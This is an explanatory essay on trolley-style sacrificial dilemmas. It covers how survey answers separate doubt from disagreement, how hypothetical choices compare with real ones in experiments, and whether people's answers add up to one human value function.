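# Doubt and disagreement in people's answers to life-and-death dilemmas, and whether they add up to one value function

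## The dilemmas and what a single value function would be

A sacrificial dilemma is an imagined case in which harming or killing one person would spare several others. In the best-known example, a runaway empty boxcar is rolling toward five people on a railway track. A bystander can flip a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. Researchers have put this case to tens of thousands of people. Answers vary between people, and the same person may answer differently on another day.

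Psychologists study how people's answers vary to learn how people make moral judgements. Social choice theorists, who study rules for turning many opinions into one decision, ask how to combine the answers. Philosophers ask whether there is one correct answer behind them. All three also ask whether the answers add up to a single value function, a rule that gives every outcome or action a number, so that anyone who knows the rule can rank any two and measure the difference between them.

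### What a survey can ask

Researchers can ask several different questions about the boxcar, and an answer to one does not answer the others. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) showed website visitors a picture of each of the two possible decisions and asked, "What should the man in blue do?" Respondents to this question judge what is right. The bystander in such questions is usually someone other than the respondent. In the survey for *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma* (2022), he is called Joe, and respondents assess what he might do.

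In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025), researchers at University College London changed the bystander to "you" and asked respondents how likely they would be to act, from 0 to 100%. Their answers are stated choices. Judgements and stated choices are both personal answers, since respondents give them from their own point of view, but they can differ a good deal. The paper cites a 2015 study by Gold and colleagues in which 85% of people said they would act but only 65.1% thought acting was permissible.

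The London respondents also estimated how many people out of 100 would find the action morally acceptable. Unlike a personal answer, this predicted answer can be checked by asking 100 people. The blogger dynomight collected both kinds of answer from readers and plotted them separately, reasoning that the blog's readers are unusual and their own opinions are a poor guide to everyone else's.

The wording of a judgement question matters too. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) found that everybody she asked thought it permissible for the driver of a runaway trolley to turn it onto one person, but only some thought morality requires it. A respondent who thinks the bystander may flip the switch, but need not, has no straightforward answer to "What should the man in blue do?" and still has to pick a picture.

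### Switch, Loop and Footbridge

The boxcar case above is Switch. Two others usually accompany it. In Loop the side track curves back toward the five, and the boxcar would reach them from behind if the one person's body did not bring it to a halt. In Footbridge there is no side track. The bystander stands on a bridge beside a large person, and can save the five only by pushing that person into the boxcar's path. (The bystander is too light to stop it by jumping.)

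In all three cases, acting kills one person and saves five. In Switch the death is a side effect, since the five would survive even if the side track were empty. In Footbridge the death is a means, because only the victim's body can stop the boxcar, and the bystander also has to use physical force on the victim. In Loop the body also stops the boxcar, but nobody uses physical force on the victim.

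Philosophers designed these cases to test moral principles against one another. Switch is based on a case that the British philosopher Philippa Foot wrote for an argument about abortion. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) examines a doctrine, used by Catholic writers, that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though he may not aim at it. Foot compared the driver of a runaway tram with a judge facing a mob. The driver can steer only onto a track with five men on it or a track with one. The mob holds five hostages, and the judge can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot thought most of us would tell the driver to steer toward the one man but would be appalled if the judge had the innocent man executed.

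The doctrine explains this because the driver's plan still works if the man on the track finds a foothold in the tunnel wall and survives, whereas the judge needs his victim to die. Foot had once found such arguments conclusive, but by 1967 she preferred another explanation, that people have negative duties not to injure and positive duties to give aid, and that the negative ones are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible, while the judge would be injuring one man in order to aid others.

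According to Lillehammer in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem in a 1976 paper that also contains the first footbridge case. Her 1985 article replaced the driver with a bystander to test Foot's explanation. If the bystander does nothing, he injures nobody and merely lets five people die, but if he flips the switch, he kills one. Foot's two kinds of duty therefore seem to forbid flipping it, but Thomson was confident that he may.

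Thomson built Loop to test a different idea, that the wrong lies in using a person merely as a means. Her test for "using" was whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just beforehand. The agent could do so in Switch but not in Loop, nor could a surgeon who wants to cut up a healthy patient and give his organs to five dying ones. But Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference. She concluded that the bystander may turn the trolley in Loop too, so "using" cannot be what makes the surgeon's act wrong. She then used Footbridge to state her own proposal. Pushing the man shifts the threat from five people to one, as flipping the switch does, but shoving someone off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anybody's rights.

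Arguments of this kind depend on the reader giving the same verdict as the writer. Thomson reported that everybody she had asked about Footbridge said no. But in the much larger online sample of Awad and colleagues, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, averaged over countries. That sample was self-selected, and young, college-educated men were heavily over-represented.

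The cases, which Foot and Thomson had used to test principles, became survey questions when psychologists took an interest in the verdicts themselves. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe in *Moral Dilemmas* how the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues modeled short stories on the philosophers' examples. Each story pairs an emotionally repellent act with a good result. In one, villagers are hiding from soldiers, and a mother must decide whether to smother her crying baby so that the soldiers do not find and kill everyone. Greene used the stories to test a theory of the mind, in which a fast emotional process leads people to reject the act and slower reasoning, which the stories put in conflict with it, leads them to count the lives at stake.

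### Doubt and disagreement

Suppose 1,000 people answer Footbridge and 500 say the bystander should push. That split could come from two very different populations. In one, nobody can decide, and each person in effect tosses a coin. In the other, 500 people are certain he should push and 500 are certain he should not.

The coin-tossers show doubt, which is variation within one person and can appear as low confidence, indecision, or different answers to the same question on different occasions. The two firm camps show disagreement, which is the variation between people that remains after allowing for each person's doubt. Asking everyone again would distinguish the two populations by their reversal rate, the share of respondents who answer the same question differently on two occasions. The rate would be about 50% among the coin-tossers and 0% in the firm camps.

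Most real populations presumably lie somewhere between these extremes, and a little algebra shows how to divide up the variation. Let *p* be the probability that a given person says "push" on a given occasion. The variance of the answers across the whole population then splits into two parts:

total variance = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p* between people

The average of *p*(1 − *p*) measures doubt, and the variance of *p* measures disagreement. The two always add up to 0.25 when the vote is even. That 0.25 is all doubt if everyone is a coin-tosser (*p* = 0.5) and all disagreement if everyone is in a firm camp (*p* = 0 or 1). If half the people lean toward pushing (*p* = 0.9) and half lean against it (*p* = 0.1), doubt contributes 0.09 and disagreement 0.16. The expected reversal rate is twice the doubt term, here 18%, if people answer afresh the second time instead of repeating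 what they remember saying.

A single vote cannot provide these numbers, but researchers can look for doubt in other ways. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane list lower confidence, slower answers and a feeling of being divided as typical signs that somebody experiences a case as a real dilemma. A questionnaire can also let people decline to choose. PhilPeople's *Trolley problem*, part of a 2020 survey of philosophers, offered 1,736 respondents more than two answers to Switch. About 63% accepted or leaned toward switching and 13% toward not switching. Another 8% were undecided, 6% said that there is no fact of the matter, and 5% found the question too unclear to answer. The undecided are in doubt, but people who say that there is no fact of the matter may not be, and they disagree with both of the larger groups about what kind of question it is. A forced choice between two pictures would have counted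 all of these people on one side or the other.

### Rankings and scales

A value function contains more information than an order of preference. Take three outcomes for one person: no harm, the loss of a leg, and death. Suppose two imaginary respondents, Anna and Ben, value them as follows.

| Outcome | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of a leg | −10 | −90 |
| Death | −100 | −100 |

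Anna and Ben rank the outcomes identically, but they can still choose differently between losing a leg for certain and a gamble with a 50% risk of death and otherwise no harm. If they weight each outcome by its probability, the gamble is worth −50 to both. Losing a leg is worth −10 to Anna, so she gives up the leg, and −90 to Ben, so he takes the gamble. Anna would be indifferent if the risk of death were 10%, and Ben if it were 90%. If harms to different people simply add up, Anna would let nine people lose a leg to save one life, while Ben would not let two.

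A ranking fixes only the order, so any numbers in that order represent it equally well. A scale that measures differences also fixes the ratios between those differences, but its zero point and unit are still arbitrary. For example, multiplying Anna's numbers by 3 and adding 7 changes her values for no harm, a lost leg and death from 0, −10 and −100 to 7, −23 and −293. A lost leg is still one tenth of the way from no harm to death, and she makes the same choices.

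Yes-or-no answers to the trolley cases reveal little about such proportions. A respondent might count each death as −1 and subtract a further *s* for diverting the trolley or *f* for pushing a person. Acting in Switch is then better than doing nothing if −1 − *s* is greater than −5, that is, if *s* is less than 4. On this model, somebody who would flip the switch but would not push has *s* below 4 and *f* above 4, but *f* could be 5 or 5,000. A researcher could narrow it down by asking about more people on the track. If the respondent refuses to push for five people but agrees for fifty, *f* is between 4 and 49.

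Some people would refuse whatever the number, so no finite *f* fits their answers. Thomson held a view somewhat like this, that rights "trump" utilities, so saving more lives does not by itself justify infringing a right. She also thought that knowing which of two acts is worse does not settle which a person may do. If she was right about that, people who judge pushing impermissible need not be placing it on any scale of better and worse, and deriving a value function from their judgements requires a further assumption.

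### Three meanings of "one human value function"

A single value function can mean one that everyone already shares, so that people's answers differ only because of error. On this reading, Anna and Ben value legs and lives the same way, and at least one of them has misjudged or misreported those values. *Survey Results* (2016), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives a reason to hope this is true: some forms of consequentialism, the family of views that judge acts by their results, are more elegant if everyone agrees deep down and people merely fail to think their preferences through. However, the blogger kept running into clashes of intuition that did not look like that. Researchers can test this reading by checking whether disagreement shrinks once they allow for doubt, misunderstanding and carelessness. Reversal rates alone cannot settle the question, because a person can make the same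 mistake every time.

A constructed function combines different people's answers under a chosen rule. Averaging Anna's −10 and Ben's −90 gives −50 for a lost leg, a value that neither of them holds. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried a more elaborate method. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about what matters in divisive situations, such as advising someone on abortion, and participants then said which of two values was wiser in a given context. The aim was a structure that engineers could turn into an objective function, the quantity a machine-learning system is trained to maximise. Such a function is possible even when people disagree. The case for one depends on whether different reasonable rules give similar results from the same answers, and whether the people who gave those answers accept the outcome. In this trial,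 89% of participants called the result fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest.

An idealised function is the one on which people would converge if they were better informed and reflected longer, even if nobody holds it now. Researchers can look for signs of it by giving people facts, arguments or time and checking whether their answers move closer together, but they can't observe the end of the process, so any conclusion about it is an extrapolation. It also matters whether people who have already thought for a very long time agree. Thomson eventually changed her mind about Switch and denied that the bystander may turn the trolley. The philosopher William FitzPatrick, in a chapter of the volume Lillehammer edited, argues that she was right the first time.

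## What an answer to a hypothetical dilemma measures

The evidence about "one human value function", in any of its three meanings, comes largely from people's answers to questions, and those answers depend on more than their values. Two people who value lives identically can answer Footbridge differently if one of them doubts that a body would stop a boxcar or doesn't want to sound callous. The difference looks like a moral disagreement to a researcher who sees only their answers.

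### Between a value and an answer

People's answers can depend on whether they are asked what they would do or what is permissible. Gold and colleagues (2015) showed that more people may choose to act than judge acting permissible. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, mention two possible explanations for gaps of this kind. One is that separate mental processes produce judgements and actions. The other, which they call obvious, is that people consider more than permissibility when they decide what to do. For example, a bystander might believe he has no right to kill one person but still flip the switch because he can't bear to watch five people die. On either explanation, what people say they would do is an unreliable guide to what they think is right.

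Respondents may also reject the premises. Footbridge stipulates that pushing the large person will certainly save the five, but nobody can make a respondent believe it. Take the earlier model, in which somebody counts each death as −1 and subtracts a further *f* for pushing a person. If she thinks the push will work with probability *q*, pushing is worth −1 − *f* − 5(1 − *q*) to her and doing nothing is worth −5. Pushing is then better only if

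*f* < 5*q* − 1

If she is certain that the push will work (*q* = 1), the threshold is 4, as before. If she gives it an even chance, the threshold falls to 1.5. She will then refuse even if her *f* is only 2, and a researcher who assumes that she believed the story will conclude that her *f* is at least 4. If *q* is below 0.2, she will refuse even if she has no objection to pushing itself. Most people probably find it easier to believe that a switch diverts a boxcar, so disbelief could account for part of the difference between answers to Switch and Footbridge.

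Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, worried that studies of sacrificial dilemmas lack realism in several ways: participants may not take the story seriously, it resembles little in their lives, and it may not prompt the thinking that a real case would. *Trolleys, triage and Covid-19* (2022) reports three studies, with 2,298 participants, of attitudes to a more realistic case, the rationing of intensive care among coronavirus patients. Support for utilitarian policies, which aim at the greatest total benefit, was elevated, although people's general moral attitudes had not shifted since before the pandemic. The researchers warned that results from unrealistic scenarios might not carry over to real dilemmas. That is plausible, but triage differs from Footbridge in more than realism, because a doctor who gives the last ventilator to one patient is not using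 another patient's body to save him.

Finally, respondents may give the answer that makes them look trustworthy. Nobody dies if they say "I would never push him" in a hypothetical dilemma, but saying they would push him may put people off.

### An experiment with mice

The obvious check is to compare what people say with what they do. Researchers cannot expose unwilling people to serious harm, so the Ghent University psychologists Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets used mice in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). First, 208 students took an online survey of ten hypothetical dilemmas, rating on a five-point scale how appropriate it was to sacrifice the few for the many. One to two weeks later, 192 of them faced the real version in a laboratory, one at a time. Each saw two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse, both connected to an electroshock machine. An experimenter said that the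 five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, and the students learned this immediately afterwards. Another 83 students from the same pool rated the ten dilemmas, read a description of the mouse experiment, and said whether they would press the button.

In the real version, 16% of students left the five mice to be shocked, against 34% in the hypothetical version. The ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted who said they would press the imaginary button, with the odds of a "yes" roughly doubling for each unit on the measure (odds ratio 2.14). For the real button the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1, the value that means no association. Personality measures also did not predict what students did in the laboratory,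 although those who scored higher on a psychopathy questionnaire were more willing to sacrifice the few in the online dilemmas, as earlier research had found.

The ratings did predict how the students felt about their real decision. Those who had approved more of sacrificing the few reported less doubt and discomfort, and if they pressed the button, they did so sooner. So the hypothetical answers measured something that carried over to the laboratory, even if it didn't determine the choice.

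Bostyn and colleagues could only speculate about the reason for the gap. They suggested that people without experience of such situations may misjudge their own inclinations, or may use hypothetical answers to signal virtue. The second explanation is harder to accept because an experimenter was in the room while the students decided about the real mice, so a student who wanted to look good had at least as much reason to try there as in an online questionnaire. Signalling could still explain the gap if sparing five mice looked better in person than on paper.

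Many participants also suspected that the real version of the choice might be fake, which complicates the comparison with the imaginary one. After the experiment, students said they had been 55% sure, on average, that the mice would not be shocked. However, only 12 were completely certain, most students felt very uncomfortable, and allowing for scepticism did not change the results.

### Objections and replies

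In one of four commentaries the journal published, Colman and colleagues pointed out that they had already compared hypothetical and real decisions and found the opposite. In their experiment, five children in a Ugandan orphanage would lose a meal unless the participant clicked a switch, which would make one other child lose a meal instead. The table shows the percentage of participants who clicked the switch or said they would.

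| Victims and participants | Hypothetical | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, students in Ghent | 66% | 84% |
| Children losing meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Children losing meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

Gold and colleagues also objected that the mouse experiment did not test what it set out to test. The students judged what was appropriate in the ten dilemmas, but in the mouse dilemma they either said what they would do or actually made the choice. Nobody asked them whether redirecting the shock was right. A mismatch between their online ratings and their use of the button could therefore reflect the difference between judging and choosing, as well as the difference between imagined and real situations. In their own work with Ugandan meals, Gold and colleagues had collected both judgements and real actions. Significantly more people judged it permissible to click a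 switch than to drag a photo of the single child into the path of the threat, as in Footbridge, but the proportions who actually did these things did not differ significantly. Even so, people's judgements of rightness were related to their behaviour.

Their last complaint was that participants who know about the Milgram experiments, in which an actor only pretended to receive shocks, may suspect deception when an experimenter promises to shock a mouse.

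Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, replied that the two experiments involved different kinds of harm. The mice were in the room and about to be hurt, whereas the meals were a benefit introduced by the experiment, for children on another continent who would receive them weeks later. The orphanage ended up with more food than before whatever participants clicked. On deception, they argued that disbelief depends on how credible the set-up looks when people decide, whether or not the experimenter then delivers the shock. They had also measured disbelief. The first reply seems right, but it also limits their own result. If the type of harm can reverse the direction of the gap, students' behaviour toward mice is weak evidence of what they would do to people.

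Another group of commentators accepted the findings but denied that they discredit hypothetical dilemmas. They argued that few people ever face a trolley-like decision, but everyone judges those who do. Bostyn and Roets agreed that how people think about such cases is worth knowing, even if their answers don't predict their behaviour. But they thought trolley-like decisions were more common than the commentators claimed, since even a white lie sets an active wrong against a greater good.

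The ratings significantly predicted the hypothetical choice but not the real one. Evans and Brandt pointed out that this does not establish that the two associations differ, and when they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets conceded that their study had too little statistical power to settle this, but maintained that the real-life sample was large enough to detect an association as strong as the hypothetical one. Their published figures cast doubt on this, because the odds ratio of 1.35 for the real choice and its test statistic imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the odds ratio of 2.14 for the hypothetical choice. Only about 30 students left the five mice to be shocked, too few for a precise estimate. The experiment is good evidence that students acted more often than others said they would, but it is only weak evidence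 that hypothetical answers don't predict real choices.

### Real shocks for people

Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) then ran a larger experiment with human victims and real shocks, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, which tested 794 participants in two studies. Bostyn describes the procedure in an essay for a general audience, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Participants first answered hypothetical dilemmas, including a trolley case and one about bombing a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. Two weeks later, each met three people who were working with the experimenters and had electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant walked up to the third, looked them in the eye and pressed a button on their shoulder.

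This time the hypothetical answers did predict behaviour, "moderately" according to the paper's abstract, though Bostyn's essay calls the connection "only very modest". The study deserves more weight than the mouse experiment because it had about four times as many participants, so it could better detect a weak link, and because its victims were human, as in most of the hypothetical dilemmas. The first study also varied how physically close the participant was to the people at risk, and the second varied their gender. Neither had a significant effect on what participants chose.

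After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third switched. Bostyn writes that the first decision gave no information about the second. The switching rate is consistent with this, because if 79% of participants had chosen the more popular option each time, independently of their earlier choice, 2 × 0.79 × 0.21, or about 33%, would have switched.

Most of those who switched wanted to spread the harm fairly, so their change of mind need not indicate doubt. The second question differed from the first because somebody had already been hurt. If a participant shocked the single person in the first round, doing so again gives that person two shocks, while switching makes three shocks in total, one for each person. Repeating the first choice is better if only the total matters. But if the participant squares the number of shocks each person receives and adds up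 the results, repeating scores 4 and switching scores 3, so switching does less harm by that measure. A person with stable values can therefore make opposite choices in the two rounds, as long as those values take into account who has already suffered. Trolley cases leave this out, since they involve only one decision and the people on the tracks have no history.

Participants also gave reasons that no count of shocks can capture. Some thought pain was easier to bear with others, so the person sitting alone was already worse off. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim and left the matter to fate. These people may have had no preference about who should be hurt, but their inaction looks the same as a principled refusal to harm.

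### Tests with money at stake

Economists have tried to give such choices real consequences without hurting anybody. In *Ends versus Means* (2024), Bénabou, Falk and Henkel had university participants play several games in which they could reach a better result by doing something questionable, such as lying. One was a trolley dilemma with charitable donations. A donation was going to save one life, statistically, and participants could stop it so that three lives would be saved elsewhere. About a quarter did not intervene. Across the games, participants gave up the better result in between 20% and 44% of choices, and the economists found no evidence that the same people did so each time.

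Two reviewers assessed the paper for The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research. Both praised the approach but doubted that some of the games captured the moral rules they were meant to represent. One of them, Valerio Capraro, noted that there are many such rules. Somebody who won't lie but will divert a donation may hold both attitudes firmly. David Reinstein, who managed the evaluation, thought the lie in the experiment felt more like bluffing at poker. The findings count against sorting people into those who follow rules and those who judge by consequences, but they don't show whether each person's attitude to a particular rule is stable.

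In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) left a longer gap between the hypothetical and the real choice than most of these experiments did. He invited people who had answered imaginary life-and-death trolley questions four to five years earlier to play a game with bags of money on the tracks. Each bag was another participant's one-dollar bonus, and the trolley destroyed whatever it ran over. The 301 participants made choices in 15 layouts, knowing that the experimenter might carry one out. People who had always minimised deaths in the old questions were more likely to minimise lost bonuses than those who had let the larger number die at least once.

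The link is striking after so long, but it may have little to do with moral principle. Some layouts contained no conflict, such as five bags on the main track and none on the other, and anyone who did nothing there was either careless or had an unusual aim. The most reliable predictor of people's choices was their score on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people resist an answer that comes to mind quickly but is wrong. Dickinson suggests that whatever this test measures may connect the old choices with the new. Most participants also destroyed as few bonuses as possible in every layout that had bags on both tracks, so we can learn little from the game about people who would refuse to sacrifice anyone when lives are at stake.

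### Do sacrificial answers reveal utilitarian values?

Even an honest answer from someone who accepts every premise of a dilemma may not show what researchers think it shows. Psychologists usually call a willingness to sacrifice one person for several "utilitarian". They call a refusal "deontological", a term for ethical theories based on duties and prohibitions. Kahane (2015) argues in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that the "utilitarian" label is a mistake.

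Part of Kahane's case is that some of the stories were badly chosen. In one item from the set that Greene and his colleagues introduced, respondents judged whether it was appropriate to murder an annoying architect, which no utilitarian would recommend. Kahane also draws on Rosas and Koenigs, who found that other stories mix several reasons for the sacrifice, such as that it saves the respondent's own life or that the victim is about to die anyway. Someone who agrees to such a sacrifice may not be trying to save as many people as possible. Researchers could fix these faults by writing better stories.

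Kahane's main argument would apply even if the stories were perfect. Utilitarianism is distinctive in requiring people always to produce the greatest possible total welfare and to count everyone's welfare equally, including that of strangers and animals. Few people who would flip the switch believe anything like that. They can reach the same verdict from the ordinary ideas that killing is normally wrong, that saving more lives is better than saving fewer, and that a great enough benefit can outweigh a rule. A respondent who approves of pushing has set aside one rule in one situation, whereas utilitarians reject every rule that stands in the way of the best result. Kahane cites evidence that people who approve of pushing are no more willing than others to set aside a rule against lying.

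Despite Kahane's objection, the answers are useful to a researcher who only wants to know how many people think the bystander should push, since it hardly matters for that purpose what the answer is called. The objection matters more when someone uses the answer to infer the rest of a person's values. A respondent who would sacrifice one stranger to save five may still save his own child rather than five strangers, and a value function that gives every life the same weight would then predict the wrong choice for him. To learn whether he would, the researcher has to ask about the child as well.

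The psychopathy results are consistent with this. Some people may approve of sacrifices because harming others bothers them little, so the same answer could come from concern for the five or indifference to the one. Psychopathy did not predict which students acted in the laboratory, and Bostyn and colleagues argued from this that those who acted did so out of genuine concern for the greater good. That may be right, but so few students refused that a weak association is hard to rule out.

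### Using the answers as data about values

The experiments offer no fixed correction for the difference between what people say and what they do that someone could use to build a value function from these answers. Going by the percentages above, the adjustment would be 18 points upward for mice, 11 points downward for British participants deciding about meals, and 24 points downward for Chinese ones. It also isn't obvious that behaviour should be the standard. The participants who left the shocks to fate acted on a wish to avoid responsibility, and they might not want anyone to count it among their values. If the aim is to learn what people think is right, a considered judgement may be better evidence than something they did in 20 seconds with an experimenter watching.

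A researcher can ask separately what is right and what the respondent would do, and then ask whether the respondent believed that the action would work. In the model above, with an estimate of *q*, a refusal is evidence that *f* is at least 5*q* − 1 rather than at least 4. Asking for reasons, as in the human-shock experiment, can also help distinguish a person who thinks that harming is wrong from one who would rather not choose.

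A weak correlation between words and deeds may also reflect noise in both. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

where reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect consistency. The ten online dilemmas in the mouse experiment had a reliability of 0.86 taken together, but the behaviour was a single press of a button. If the reliability of that press were 0.3, the observed correlation could not exceed about 0.51, even if both measured exactly the same values. How far words and deeds really diverge therefore depends on how often people would change their answer if they faced the same dilemma again.

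## Doubt and changes of mind within one person

Someone who says today that the bystander in Footbridge should push may say next week that he should not. A researcher needs to know how often people reverse their answers in this way to estimate how much of a split vote is disagreement between people. The share of people who say "yes" and the reversal rate are enough for a first estimate.

### From reversals to doubt

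Suppose person *i* says "yes" with probability *pᵢ* each time they are asked. Let *m* be the average of *pᵢ* across the population, which is also the expected share of "yes" answers.

Doubt, the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), and disagreement, the variance of *pᵢ*, expand to

doubt = *m* − average of *pᵢ*²

disagreement = average of *pᵢ*² − *m*²

Adding the two lines cancels the average of *pᵢ*² and leaves *m* − *m*² = *m*(1 − *m*), the total variance when "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0.

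A person reverses by saying "yes" and then "no", or "no" and then "yes". If the second answer is independent of the first, each order has probability *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), so the person's chance of reversing is 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). The reversal rate in the population is the average of this chance across people, which equals twice the doubt.

For example, suppose a vote splits evenly and 15% of people reverse their answers. Doubt is then 0.075, and disagreement is the remaining 0.175 of the 0.25 total, or 70%. If 50% reverse, as the coin-tossers do, doubt makes up the whole total and disagreement is zero.

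When a vote is lopsided, doubt can make up a large share of the variance even if few people reverse their answers, because there is less variance to divide. If 90% of people say "no", the total variance is only 0.09. A reversal rate of 8% then gives a doubt of 0.04, or 44% of the total, which is a larger share than in the even vote with 15% reversals.

The correlation between people's first and second answers already accounts for this. Under the same assumptions, it equals disagreement's share of the total variance, because one person's two answers are linked only by that person's own *pᵢ*. In the example with an even vote and 15% reversals, the correlation would be 0.7. The same reasoning applies to ratings on a scale.

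These estimates assume that each person's answers are independent, but they aren't if people remember what they said before. Suppose a third of respondents remember their first answer and repeat it. An observed reversal rate of 15% then means that the other two thirds reverse 22.5% of the time. If the people who remember are otherwise like the rest, doubt is 0.1125, and disagreement's share falls from 70% to 55%. Researchers can wait longer between sessions so that people forget, but this also gives people more time to reconsider, and the formula counts any change in *pᵢ* as doubt.

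### The same dilemmas a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge six sacrificial dilemmas twice, 6–8 days apart. Participants rated whether the agent should act on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", with "Neither" in the middle. The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make the stories harder to recognise. They counted a reversal only when a rating crossed the midpoint. After another week, 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time.

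| Dilemma | What the agent would do | Reversals, first week | Reversals, second week | Correlation, first week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | Kill a patient during surgery for his organs | 8% | 6% | 0.61 |
| Footbridge | Push a large man off a bridge | 10% | 7% | 0.72 |
| Baby | Smother a crying baby to hide from soldiers | 12% | 10% | 0.74 |
| Shark | Make a noise that draws a shark to one swimmer | 16% | 17% | 0.62 |
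| Expedition | Cut a fellow hostage's throat | 16% | 15% | 0.66 |
| Gas | Push a switch that sends poison gas to one worker | 20% | 16% | 0.55 |

On average, 14% of participants reversed their answers in the first week. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, so these were not small adjustments near the midpoint. Roughly another 11% switched to or from "Neither".

The average correlation was 0.66, so by the reasoning above, about two thirds of the variance in the ratings came from disagreement and one third from doubt. In the second week the correlation rose to 0.74, which puts the share from disagreement closer to three quarters. Transplant illustrates the problem with lopsided votes. It had the fewest reversals, presumably because most people reject killing the patient, but its correlation was lower than Footbridge's.

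Gas, which is Switch with poison instead of a boxcar, had twice as many reversals as Footbridge. People seem less settled about redirecting a threat than about pushing someone, even though philosophers often treat Switch as the easy case.

Doubt seems to be spread quite evenly among people who pass an attention check. A few careless or fickle people could not have produced most of these reversals. If every participant had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, we would expect 40% to reverse on none of the six, 39% on one, 16% on two and 4% on three or more. The actual figures were 46%, 33%, 16% and about 5%.

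It also isn't limited to trolley stories. In the thesis *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren compared judgements about sacrificial dilemmas with answers to two questionnaires about general moral statements, and found them similarly stable on three measures. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also cite a 2017 experiment by Helzer and colleagues in which the correlation between two sessions was again 0.66. The match is less impressive than it looks because Helzer and colleagues first averaged each participant's answers to five dilemmas, which should cancel some of the fluctuation.

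How much 14% matters depends on how the answers are used. Some psychologists use a single dilemma to classify a person as utilitarian or deontological, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that about one person in seven would get a different label a week later. They also see a problem for philosophers who treat verdicts on cases as data that a moral theory must fit. If a person gives incompatible verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances, at least one is wrong, and we can't tell which from the verdicts alone.

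### Did people change their minds for a reason?

Philosophers need not worry about reversals if they come from people thinking about the dilemma and reaching a better view. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of this in three ways.

At the end, participants reported whether they had thought about the dilemmas between sessions or discussed them with anyone, and whether they had changed their minds as a result. About 16% said they had changed their minds, and these people accounted for about 19% of the reversals in the first week, hardly more than their share of the sample. People are often wrong about why their judgements change, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that reflection caused most of the reversals.

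The researchers also tested whether reversals were more common among people who are open-minded, enjoy thinking, or do well at cognitive reflection. Open-mindedness made no detectable difference. People who enjoy thinking reversed slightly more often, though the short questionnaire used to measure this was unreliable. Those who did better at cognitive reflection reversed slightly less often.

Finally, the researchers tested whether changes persisted. Someone who changes their answer for a good reason should stick to the new one, but participants who reversed in the first week had about five times the odds of reversing again in the second. The researchers took this as evidence that the changes were not reasoned.

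The strength of that evidence depends on how often people would reverse again if their views never changed and their answers merely fluctuated. Somebody who had gone from "yes" to "no" would go back with probability *pᵢ*, and somebody who had gone from "no" to "yes" would go back with probability 1 − *pᵢ*. For any given *pᵢ*, the two kinds of reversal are equally common, so on average half of those who reversed would do so again. If every reversal were a lasting change of view, almost none would. The published odds and reversal rates imply that roughly a third of those who reversed in the first week did so again, or perhaps somewhat more. Fluctuation could therefore account for most of the reversals, but a sizeable minority could be lasting changes. Memory complicates this estimate, because people who remember their second answer are less likely to reverse again.

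### Choosing who gets a kidney

Two sessions can show that a person's answers vary, but finding out what that person usually says takes more sessions. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the same questions over up to five sessions. Two earlier, smaller experiments in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), with 30 and 82 participants, used up to ten sessions over two weeks.

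Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient: number of dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, expected working hours after the operation, past drinking, past violent crimes, obesity, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Each session had 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes, with an average gap of around 45 hours between sessions. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions.

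Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. In two of them, one patient was better on seven features and the other on one. In another two, each patient was better on two features and they were equal on the rest. In the last two, each patient was better on four. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions on the screen each time so that people would not recognise a pair.

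The researchers calculated how often each participant departed from his or her usual answer for each pair of patients, meaning the answer he or she gave at least half the time. On average, participants departed from it about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so less often when one patient was better on seven features.

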